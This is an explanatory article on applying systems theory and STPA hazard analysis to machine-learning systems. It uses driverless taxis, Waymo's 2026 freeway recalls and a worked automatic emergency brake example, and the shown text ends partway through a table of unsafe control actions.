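# Systems theory and systems engineering for robust machine-learning systems in their environments

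## What it means for a machine-learning system to be robust in its environment

A machine-learning system is robust in its environment when the whole system keeps doing its job safely even if the model errs, the surroundings change or a neighbouring system breaks down. Machine learning makes software by fitting a program, the model, to examples instead of writing out its rules. The model rarely works alone, so the system also includes the sensors that feed it, the programs that act on its outputs, the people who supervise it and the company that decides where to use it. Systems engineering is the practice of designing and running things with many interacting parts, such as aircraft, hospitals and power grids, so that the whole does its job. It draws on systems theory, which took shape in the 1930s and 1940s, when Norbert Wiener in control engineering and Ludwig von Bertalanffy in biology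 looked for principles common to all organised wholes.

Suppose a driverless taxi is driving down a one-lane street with parked cars on both sides when an ambulance comes up behind it. The taxi's vision model correctly detects the flashing lights. The driving software has a rule to stop and stay still when an emergency vehicle approaches, so the taxi stops. The software also calls a remote operator, whose contract allows three minutes to respond. The operator responds and moves the taxi out of the way within two minutes. The ambulance reaches its patient two minutes late, and the patient dies. Every part met its specification, but the engineers who wrote the stopping rule were thinking of wide streets, where an ambulance can drive around a stopped car.

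### Systems, controllers and loops

A *system* is a set of interacting parts, including people and organisations, that an analyst has chosen to treat as one unit. The *boundary* separates those parts from the *environment*, which is everything outside the system that affects it or is affected by it. Where the analyst draws the boundary determines which problems look fixable. If the system is only the car, the operator's three minutes are a fixed condition of the environment, like the width of the street, but if the system is the whole taxi company, they are a contract term that someone can renegotiate.

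An *emergent property* is a property of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics engineer at MIT, illustrates this with a valve in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. An engineer can measure on a bench how reliably the valve opens, but whether it is safe depends on the plant around it. Likewise, whether it is safe for a vehicle to hold still depends on the street.

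Leveson's approach to safety rests on the control loop. A *controller* is a person, organisation or program that acts on a process to keep it within limits. It sends a command to an actuator, such as a brake. The actuator changes the process, and disturbances from the environment change it too. A sensor measures the result and reports back to the controller, which picks the next command:

controller → actuator → controlled process → sensor → controller

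The sensor's report is feedback, and it completes a *feedback loop*, in which the system's output changes its later input. The controller chooses commands using its *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the thing it controls. This model is a mental picture if the controller is a person and a set of stored values if it is a program.

Leveson lists four conditions for control: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, had the first three. But the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light to show their position, so assumed the crew had shut them. The ship capsized and 193 people died. Delay can cause similar harm if the process changes before a correct report arrives.

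### Robust, reliable, resilient, safe

*Reliability* is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions, so a system can be reliable even when its specification is bad. Investigators attributed the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to spurious signals from its landing legs as they unfolded during the descent. Such noise was normal, and the software engineers had instructions to treat those signals as touchdown. The legs and the software both performed reliably, but the program shut off the descent engines too early and the spacecraft crashed.

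*Safety* concerns losses, the outcomes that a system's stakeholders will not accept. Leveson defines it as the absence of accidents. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it through risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. By this definition, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. Anyone who puts a learned component into a car in practice accepts the second definition, since such a component always makes some errors.

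*Resilience* has no settled meaning, but the most useful definition is how quickly and fully a system recovers after a disturbance has stopped it from doing its job. The operator who moves the taxi after two minutes provides some resilience, but that recovery is too slow for the patient.

*Robustness* is how well a system keeps doing its job safely when specified disturbances occur. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) divide any application into a system, a task and an environment, and call the system robust if its performance changes little when the task or the environment changes. They add that robustness comes in degrees and is judged by comparison. For example, a car that does somewhat worse in snow may still be more robust than other cars, because snow makes driving harder for all of them. Machine-learning researchers also use the word in other senses.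 *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a literature review, calls the concept ill-defined and distinguishes robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to natural changes.

"The taxi is robust" is not yet a claim, because it doesn't specify a function, a disturbance or a level of performance. The following claim specifies all three: "In rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, on streets with at least two lanes, the taxi leaves a free path for emergency vehicles in at least 999 encounters out of 1,000." Someone could test this claim, and it clearly excludes one-lane streets.

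Whether a system is robust depends as much on the chosen function as on the chosen disturbance. Jensen and colleagues describe an invariant vehicle, which drives the same way whatever the lighting, temperature or state of the road. It may be robust when judged by delivery time, but on ice it would do badly by any measure of safety. A responsive vehicle slows down when snow covers the road, and an adaptive one learns how dust affects its braking. An invariant design needs no time to react, but responsive and adaptive designs can cope with a wider range of changes.

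### How many responses are enough

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, worked out how far responding can go. The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns variety, which is the number of different states something can take. Ashby pictured regulation as a game on a table. A disturbance picks the row, the regulator sees it and picks the column, and the cell gives the outcome. For the taxi the table might look like this:

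| Disturbance | Hold still | Drive on to the next gap | Reverse to the last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance behind, room to pass | passes | delay | crash |
| Ambulance behind, one lane | delay | passes | crash |
| Ambulance in front, one lane | delay | crash | passes |

A taxi that can only hold still gets the good outcome in one of the three rows. It needs all three responses to let the ambulance pass every time.

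Ashby proved the general rule for a stricter kind of table, in which no column contains the same outcome twice. Let the table have *r* disturbances and *c* responses. The regulator picks one cell in each row and tries to keep the outcomes alike. Since no column repeats an outcome, the regulator can get any given outcome at most once per column, and so in at most *c* rows. Covering all *r* rows then takes at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes, however clever the strategy. With variety *V* measured in logarithms, the rule becomes a subtraction:

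V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Outcomes repeat in real tables, as when a tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same harmless bump. This buffering subtracts a further term, *K*, from the right-hand side. A popular version of the law omits *K* and requires at least as many responses as there are disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, warn that this version does not hold in general. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated world using only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements.

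An engineer can thus add responses, add buffering, or let in fewer disturbances, such as by keeping the taxis out of one-lane streets. More responses help only if the regulator can tell the disturbances apart. In Ashby's terms, its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. Having three manoeuvres does not help a taxi if its vision model detects flashing lights but not the width of the street. The law is also purely arithmetical, so engineers cannot use it to decide which disturbances belong in the table.

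### Are some accidents unavoidable?

Every extra response can also interact with the rest of the system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow built a theory around such interactions. In this theory, a system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part rapidly changes many others. For example, if ten taxis get stuck at once and share one operator who needs two minutes for each, the last taxi blocks its street for twenty minutes.

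Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that no one can foresee or prevent, which he called normal accidents, and that people should not build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic. He argued that safety measures add complexity of their own. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

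*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) agrees with Perrow that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents, but disputes that those accidents are inevitable. It argues that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, meaning duplicate parts and checks. Engineers can also remove a hazardous material, fit interlocks, or loosen the coupling, and many of these steps make a system simpler. The paper's main example is air traffic control, whose designers divided the sky into sectors with few, carefully limited handovers and kept enough space between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Engineers also don't always need to foresee the cause of an accident to protect against it. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats without a list of every way it might sink.

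That is a good answer to the claim that nobody *can* prevent these accidents, but Perrow's pessimism about whether anybody will is harder to dismiss. Dulac and colleagues grant that designers choose tightly coupled designs because they often deliver more function and efficiency, and that how much risk to accept is partly a moral and political question.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative is an accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), set out on the basis of systems theory. Older models describe an accident as a chain of failures, and prevention as breaking a link. STAMP treats safety as a control problem and has three basic concepts:

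- Constraints are limits on behaviour that keep the system out of hazards, such as "the descent engines stay on until the spacecraft reaches the surface". A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable.
- A hierarchy of controllers, from software and operators up through managers to regulators, enforces the constraints, each level on the one below.
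- Every controller has a process model, which can be wrong.

An accident happens when the controls do not enforce the constraints, even if no component breaks. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The government had earlier closed a public testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the ministries, so the upper levels of the hierarchy had lost their feedback.

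The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, shows the same thing in machinery. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators restarting a reactor warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, the plant's exhaust-gas system. The protection system worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated them.

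Almost any accident can be explained afterward by a missing control, so such explanations are weak evidence that STAMP would have prevented it. A stronger test is whether STPA, the hazard-analysis method Leveson based on STAMP, finds problems before an accident. STAMP also measures risk by how well controls enforce the constraints, whereas the National Academies use frequency and severity. STAMP's measure suits software, which does not wear out at a measurable rate, but it does not give regulators a number to compare with a tolerable level of risk.

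### What a learned component changes

Leveson traces nearly all serious accidents involving software to flaws in the requirements, not to coding errors. The evidence includes Lutz's study of 387 software errors found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from requirements that did not match what the system needed and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

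For a learned component, training data replace much of the written requirement. For example, a collection of labelled pictures specifies what an ambulance looks like. A gap in the data is like a missing line in a conventional program's requirements, but it is much harder for a reviewer to spot. According to the National Academies committee, this is because camera images have so many dimensions that, pixel by pixel, every image lies far from every other, so it is hard even to define which situations the data cover. Many projects also use data gathered for another purpose.

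A learned component also has an error rate. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce errors on the training examples, but it seldom removes them all, and success on those examples does not guarantee success on new inputs. The committee compares what it calls excellent performance on ImageNet, a well-known image-labelling test, with the reliability that engineers expect of critical subsystems. The ImageNet error rate is 5 per cent, while the expected failure rates are below one in a billion. The first figure is more than fifty million times the second, although they measure different things, since a wrong label need not cause a failure.

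Suppose a much better model mislabels one image in a thousand. If a taxi's camera takes ten images a second, the model would produce 36 wrong labels an hour. Acting on several images at once could reduce the effect of these errors, but the errors are likely to repeat. Three images in a row show the same vehicle in the same light, so whatever made the model miss the vehicle in one image will probably make it miss the vehicle in the next. All three would then be wrong more often than once in a billion times, which is the rate if errors were independent.

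The errors are also hard to predict by inspecting the model, because nobody can read off what its internal features stand for. AlexNet, an influential image model from 2012, labeled a picture of a school bus an ostrich after a change too faint for a person to notice. Jensen and colleagues describe performance "cliffs", where a system that does very well in typical situations fails badly after a seemingly incidental change, yet still assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. A vision model usually takes the sensor's place in the control loop, so its mistakes enter the process model as facts, and even a flawless controller will act on them.

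### Distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. According to *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), a model often needs some ability to handle such shifts, even subtle ones, to be considered robust. Let *x* be an input, such as an image, and *y* the correct answer for it. The joint distribution *P*(*x*, *y*) is the product of *P*(*x*), how often each input occurs, and *P*(*y* | *x*), which answer is correct for it, and either factor can change between training and use.

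A change in *P*(*x*) alone can greatly increase the share of cases a model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 1 per cent of emergency vehicles by day and 10 per cent at night. On a test set with 95 per cent daytime images, it misses 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 per cent. If the taxis then do 40 per cent of their driving at night, it misses 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 per cent, about three times the rate, although the model is unchanged. When *P*(*y* | *x*) changes, answers that were right become wrong. For example, if a county lets volunteer paramedics use amber lights that were previously reserved for tow trucks, the same image calls for a different response.

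The model does not reliably signal either change. According to the National Academies committee, existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input well. The company may also take a while to notice, because inputs from the street, unlike those in the test set, don't come with correct answers.

Distribution shift has three common causes. First, the training data may come from different places or people than those the system serves, as when a company trains self-driving taxis on data from Phoenix and runs them in Boston. Second, conditions change over time, as when a city buys new ambulances or a repair shop fits a different camera. The change of catalyst at Moerdijk was a shift of this kind in a system without machine learning, because the original test result was still correct for the old catalyst but the plant no longer used it. Third, people react to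 the system itself, as when other drivers learn that the taxis always give way and begin to cut in front of them.

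## Describing the environment the system must cope with

Engineers can recognise a distribution shift only if they have written down the conditions they built the system for. They do this in five steps: choose the system's boundary, list losses and hazards, state the operating conditions, divide those conditions into scenarios, and decide what data each scenario requires. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) follows much the same sequence but puts hazard analysis after the scenarios. A short list of hazards is still useful at the start because it shows which scenarios need the most attention.

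### Where to draw the boundary

A good rule is to put everything the taxi company can change inside the system boundary, and to write down an assumption about each outside thing that matters. If the company wants to start driving on freeways, the cars, the maps, the remote operators and the staff who plan routes go inside. Road crews, police officers and the weather stay outside, with assumptions such as "crews mark every closed lane with cones" and "the highway department publishes planned closures by 6 p.m."

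If engineers draw the system's boundary too narrowly, they overlook remedies and hazards just outside it. A team that treats the driving software as the whole system will see a closed lane as a problem for the cameras. It won't consider loading the evening's planned closures into the map and routing cars around them, which may be cheaper and more dependable. It will also miss hazards that arise between departments, such as when route planners send cars to a ramp that the map team already knows is closed.

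If the system boundary is too wide, the analysis takes longer and engineers assign duties to people who never agreed to them. A team that counts the police as part of the system might write the requirement "officers face the car when they signal". Nobody at the company can enforce this, so it is an assumption, and on a busy night it will often be false.

The system's boundary can move when an agreement changes who controls what. If the highway department contracts to report every closure to the company, that data feed becomes part of the system, but a crew that forgets to report a closure is still an outside disturbance.

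### Losses and hazards

For freeway driving, the company's list of losses might be short: someone dies or is injured, or an emergency vehicle arrives late. Three hazards could lead to them:

- A taxi moves in a lane that is closed to traffic.
- A taxi stands in the path of an emergency vehicle.
- A taxi moves against a police officer's directions.

A common mistake is to list "fog" as a hazard. Fog is an environmental condition that the company can't prevent, and a taxi parked at the depot in fog is safe. Another mistake is to list causes, such as "the camera fails". A camera failure is one of many ways a taxi can end up in a closed lane, and a list of causes could grow indefinitely. A list of half a dozen hazards can cover even causes that nobody has thought of yet.

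### The operational design domain

A system's *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. The taxi company might write: "freeways in the county, by day and night, at up to 65 miles an hour, in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, with visibility of at least 150 metres and no lanes closed for construction."

Most of these conditions have a unit and a limit, so someone can check them, unlike "light rain". The construction condition is harder because excluding construction zones from the domain does not keep a taxi out of them. Crews set them up overnight, so a taxi may be inside its domain at one junction and outside it at the next. Engineers therefore have to specify how the system will detect each excluded condition and how it will respond, for example by leaving at the next exit. Dietterich's sequence includes such a fallback,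 called the minimum risk condition. If engineers can't specify a detector and a fallback, they should treat the condition as part of the domain and train the system for it.

### From scenarios to data

The National Academies committee considers a promising starting point to be a scenario catalogue, which divides the domain into an exhaustive set of situations. A scenario might be merging onto an expressway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing, with details about the weather and nearby people. The catalogue should also include any deliberate attacks that the system must withstand.

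Dietterich derives requirements from a scenario in which a truck is driving on a freeway and another vehicle cuts in from the left. The truck could hit something in front, behind or beside it, or leave the road. Given an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours, the designers choose protective behaviour, such as keeping a minimum following distance and slowing down when another vehicle overtakes. That behaviour determines how accurate the truck's perception must be, how well it must brake and how quickly its controller must respond.

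A catalogue can be complete only for the features engineers thought to list, and even these produce many combinations. Four kinds of lane closure, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five densities of traffic and three road layouts make 720 combinations. Engineers can merge combinations that call for the same response and split any that cover different hazards. They should also include events that affect many cars at once, such as the 2025 blackout in San Francisco that stalled Waymo's robotaxis.

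For a learned component, each scenario also needs a data requirement. The committee concludes in its finding 3-4 that engineers need to specify such components by the amount of training data and the "dimensions of variability" that the data must show, and that they need new tools to do this. For the scenario "a crew has closed the right lane with cones, at night", the dimensions might include the spacing of the cones, how many have fallen over, whether a truck hides some of them, and the taxi's speed.

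To estimate how much data they need, engineers collect some, train the model on growing portions of it and plot accuracy against quantity to get a learning curve. Suppose the model misses 8 per cent of coned closures after training on 1,000 examples and 4 per cent after 4,000. If quadrupling the data keeps halving the error, a 1 per cent miss rate will take 64,000 examples and a 0.5 per cent rate will take 256,000. At some point, reducing the harm from misses elsewhere in the design, for example with the map of planned closures, becomes cheaper than collecting more data. The committee describes the accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere.

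The usual practice in machine learning is instead to gather as much data as possible from any source. Dietterich objects that the system's error can be arbitrarily large if, in use, it mostly encounters situations that the data covered poorly.

Dietterich supports deliberate data collection with evidence from AdvSim, a method that takes recorded traffic and changes the paths of other vehicles in simulation until the driving system does badly. These changes increased collisions by 376 per cent. After the researchers retrained the system on the original data plus the difficult cases, it collided in 17.7 per cent of cases. This is an improvement, but the rate is still high even for deliberately hard cases, and it comes from one round of retraining in simulation.

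The committee also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, and treats good agreement between the teams as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is a weaker sign if the teams have similar backgrounds, since they may all forget the same scenario.

### New things inside the domain

Even a careful catalogue will be incomplete, because most of these systems work in what the committee calls an open world, where they meet new kinds of objects and events without leaving their domain. For example, a taxi may meet a delivery robot of a new design on a clear day, when every stated condition holds. It may also drive into thick fog, which its training data covered well but its domain excludes. Engineers therefore need both a *novelty detector*, which estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, and a *domain detector*, which estimates whether the stated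 conditions hold.

Novelty detectors compare a model's internal representation of an input with its representations of familiar inputs. They fail when the representation omits what is new. The committee calls deep learning "lazy" because training produces only the features that the training task requires. For example, a model might learn to tell police officers from other pedestrians by their uniforms. The task doesn't require it to represent what an officer's hands are doing, so it could represent an officer giving an unfamiliar hand signal the same way as one standing still, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

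Data for a novelty detector is also hard to collect. Once engineers have examples of a new object, they usually want to train the main model on them, and then the object is no longer new. They can instead vary known objects along chosen dimensions, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, or keep some kinds of object out of training and measure how often the detector flags them. The measured detection rate applies to future novelties only if they resemble the held-out ones. The committee found that nobody can check this assumption before the system is in use (finding 3-7).

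The committee therefore wants redesign to continue after launch. In finding 3-3, it calls for an "outer loop" in which the organisation detects and characterises novelties, collects data on them and retrains the system. For a new kind of vehicle, this means gathering separate data for training and verification, retraining the vision model, and changing the path-planning software so that the taxi responds properly to the vehicle once it recognises it. In Leveson's terms, the organisation is the controller in this loop and novelty is one of the disturbances. Dietterich proposes that the organisation track the numbers of anomalies and near misses, since these can reveal a new way of failing before anyone gets hurt.

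### Detecting departures from the domain

To train a domain detector, engineers collect examples of every way they can think of that the system could leave its domain, so that the examples surround the domain. The committee describes a detector for a car that may drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. Satellite positioning shows which road the car is on, and a vision model measures the light and checks for fog or rain. The vision model makes errors, which cause errors in the detector.

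Suppose engineers record 10,000 minutes of driving, of which 100 are outside the domain. The detector catches 95 per cent of those and raises false alarms in 2 per cent of the rest:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Inside the domain | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The detector is right in 98 per cent of all minutes, but it misses 5 minutes outside the domain, and only 95 of its 293 alarms (32 per cent) are true. Minutes inside the domain are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. In a stormy month with 500 minutes outside the domain, 71 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true, but it would miss 25 minutes instead of 5.

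The distribution of the missed minutes also matters. Five separate missed minutes, each followed by an alarm, are less dangerous than one five-minute drive through a construction zone, so engineers should count missed episodes as well as missed minutes.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more departures but causes more false alarms. The figures might be:

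| Threshold | Missed minutes | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 990 | 9% |
| Middle | 5 | 198 | 32% |
| High | 20 | 20 | 80% |

If a missed minute is *m* times as harmful as a false alarm, the total harm is *m* + 990 for the low threshold, 5*m* + 198 for the middle one and 20*m* + 20 for the high one. The high threshold is least harmful when *m* is below about 12, the low one when *m* is above 198, and the middle one in between. Missing a minute in a lane where people are working is probably worse than 198 needless slowdowns, which favours the low threshold.

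The harm a false alarm can do depends on how the taxi responds. If it stops in a live freeway lane, a false alarm could cause a crash. If it calls a remote operator, the operator may have too much work. At the middle threshold, each taxi raises about 1.8 alarms an hour, so an operator responsible for 20 taxis gets about 35 an hour. At two minutes each, those alarms take 70 minutes of work every hour. A better design uses two thresholds, a low one at which the taxi slows down and gathers more information, and a higher one at which it calls the operator or leaves the road.

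A mild response can also be too weak. On faster roads, Waymo's robotaxis could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator.

### Waymo's recalls over closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's cars also repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones in spring 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, they drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said that the software had given too much priority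 to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The remedy was a software update that improved recognition of freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones better and to let remote staff help more when a car entered one. These operational changes lie outside the car, so a team that had drawn the system boundary around the driving software might not have considered them. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

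On 19 November Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 vehicles, and the recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. According to the filing, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for construction.

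The three entries on 9 November were therefore the kind that Waymo had designed the June remedy to prevent. They closely resemble the events of 18 May, and they happened more than four months after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The eight earlier incidents are less clear, because Rivers and Wilkins describe closed lanes without saying whether construction had closed them.

The June remedy may still have had an effect. The June filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November documents list 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts are not directly comparable, because the fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and the June filing mentions "other events" without counting them. A fair comparison would need the number of closures the cars encountered in each period.

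On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways without waiting for such a comparison, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department noted that the latest incidents followed corrective actions for those of 18 May, and it will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates an effective fix. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the three entries to 5 November, which would put them before the software update, but the recall documents date them to 9 November.

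The department also cited a car that tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that such situations are hard for robotaxis because driving is social as well as rule-based, and people improvise. A driver who has never seen a traffic break will usually slow down and stay behind the police. This is a good reason to give the software a cautious default response to unfamiliar behaviour by officials, since no catalogue will contain every improvisation.

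The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and then something briefly hid the officer from view. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles in construction zones but did not cover this situation. A catalogue could include "an officer directs traffic" and still omit the case where a truck passes in front of the officer. Scenarios need to describe how a situation changes over several seconds, including what information the car should retain when it can no longer detect something.

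Waymo's outer loop detected problems quickly, since its safety committee met the day after the May incidents and restricted freeway driving. Its repairs were less reliable. After the June recall, the safety engineer Koopman questioned in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* how well Waymo validates such fixes. The November incidents strengthen that criticism, as does a separate investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal reported that most of those violations happened after Waymo had deployed its remedy. Waymo replies that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers. This may well be true on average, but an average over all driving can hide a high error rate in a rare scenario.

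In late November Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed freeway lanes. In the meantime it narrowed the domain by keeping its cars off freeways nationwide. That prevents this hazard without improving the software, but it ended freeway service in every operating area that had it. There were five such areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

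## Finding hazards in how the system is controlled

By Waymo's account, its cars may have entered closed lanes because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. That kind of flaw lies in how a controller chooses its actions, so engineers can overlook it even with good lists of hazards and scenarios. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that Leveson based on STAMP, examines those choices. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

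1. Define the purpose of the analysis by listing the losses, the hazards and the constraints that prevent them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, the commands that lead to a hazard because they are missing, wrong, mistimed, or last too long or too short.
4. Write *loss scenarios*, which explain why those actions could happen, or why a correct command could fail to work.

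An automatic emergency brake is a useful example because it is simple and common. It slows a car when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. Carmakers now fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the US, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

Suppose one manufacturer's cars brake automatically for pedestrians. A learned pedestrian detector examines each image from a camera facing the road and reports any pedestrian and the distance. A conventional program, the brake controller, uses these reports to decide when to brake. The driver can also brake, or can override the system by pressing the accelerator. An update team at the manufacturer retrains the detector and sends new versions to the cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety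 case for the learned component of a similar system.

### Step 1: define the purpose

The manufacturer wants to prevent two losses. Someone could die or be injured (L-1), or the car or other property could be damaged (L-2). Two hazards could lead to them:

- H-1: The car is too close to a pedestrian in its path to stop in time (L-1).
- H-2: The car brakes hard when the road ahead is clear (L-1, L-2).

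The labels in brackets link each hazard to its losses, so anyone who later wants to drop a safeguard can see what it protects. H-2 is a hazard because a truck might be close behind. "The car brakes unsafely" would be a poor description of a hazard, because the analysis is supposed to establish what "unsafe" means.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. For example, the car must stay far enough from pedestrians in its path to stop, and it must not brake hard on a clear road. Analysts can also add constraints for when prevention fails, such as "if the car is too close to stop, it must slow down as much as possible before impact". These constraints don't specify a camera or a radar, because naming a solution this early could rule out a better one.

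Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other. A car that brakes at the slightest sign of a pedestrian will rarely be in H-1 but often in H-2.

### Step 2: draw the control structure

A control structure is a set of connected feedback loops, usually drawn with the highest authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The same information fits in a table:

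| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's managers | Update team | Set targets, budgets and release rules | Test summaries, complaints, crash reports |
| Update team | Software in every car | Release or withdraw a version | Test results, recordings of automatic braking |
| Driver | Brake controller and car | Brake, accelerate, steer, switch the emergency brake off | View of the road, warning lights |
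| Brake controller | Brakes | Start, adjust and end braking | Detector's reports, car's speed |

The learned detector gives the brake controller feedback, as a sensor would. It does not choose any actions, so it is not in the first column.

To work out what feedback is needed, analysts start from each controller's responsibilities. The brake controller is responsible for braking for pedestrians, so its process model must include whether one is in the car's path, which the detector reports. The update team is responsible for keeping the detector accurate, so it needs to know which pedestrians the detector misses. Just by filling in the table, the analysts find that it gets no feedback about this. Cars record each time they brake automatically, so the team learns of needless braking, but a car has no record of a pedestrian it never detected. Drivers also complain more about needless braking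 than about near misses they blame on themselves. The team's feedback therefore pushes it towards a detector that reports fewer pedestrians.

A common mistake is to draw a data-flow diagram instead:

camera → detector → brake controller → brakes

This diagram correctly shows how signals travel, but it leaves out the driver, the update team and all the feedback. An engineer who uses it will check whether each box passes on the right data, but won't ask who could change the detector or on what evidence. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence by its purpose and authority. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but doesn't control air traffic control. Control doesn't require obedience, so a warning light belongs in the control structure even though drivers may ignore it.

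Another mistake is to treat the model as the only controller. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. It classified 29 as modelling only the system in operation and two as also modelling its development. This is a serious gap because a flaw in a learned component often originates in its data or training.

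Qi and colleagues demonstrate a remedy, DeepSTPA, on an emergency brake that learned by trial and error when to brake. They add the developers to the control structure and find unsafe control actions such as designing an incomplete reward, the score that measures the program's performance during training. A developer might, for example, penalise collisions but forget a secondary goal.

DeepSTPA also extends the structure to layers inside the neural network, which is less convincing. A layer has no goal or authority, and the resulting requirements, such as "maintain a balance between exploration and exploitation", are too vague to test. The evidence that DeepSTPA finds more than ordinary STPA is a comparison in which its own developers gave it the rating "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA the rating "partially".

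### Step 3: find the unsafe control actions

For each control action, analysts consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. The table does this for one action of each of three controllers:

| | Brake controller: brake | Driver: press the brake pedal | Update team: release a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path (H-1) | Does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path and the emergency brake has not acted (H-1) | Releases no fix when the installed detector misses people in wheelchairs (H-1) |
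| Given | Brakes hard when the road ahead is clear (H-2) | Brakes hard when the road ahead is clear (H-2) | Releases a version that reports pedestrians later on unlit roads (H-1) |
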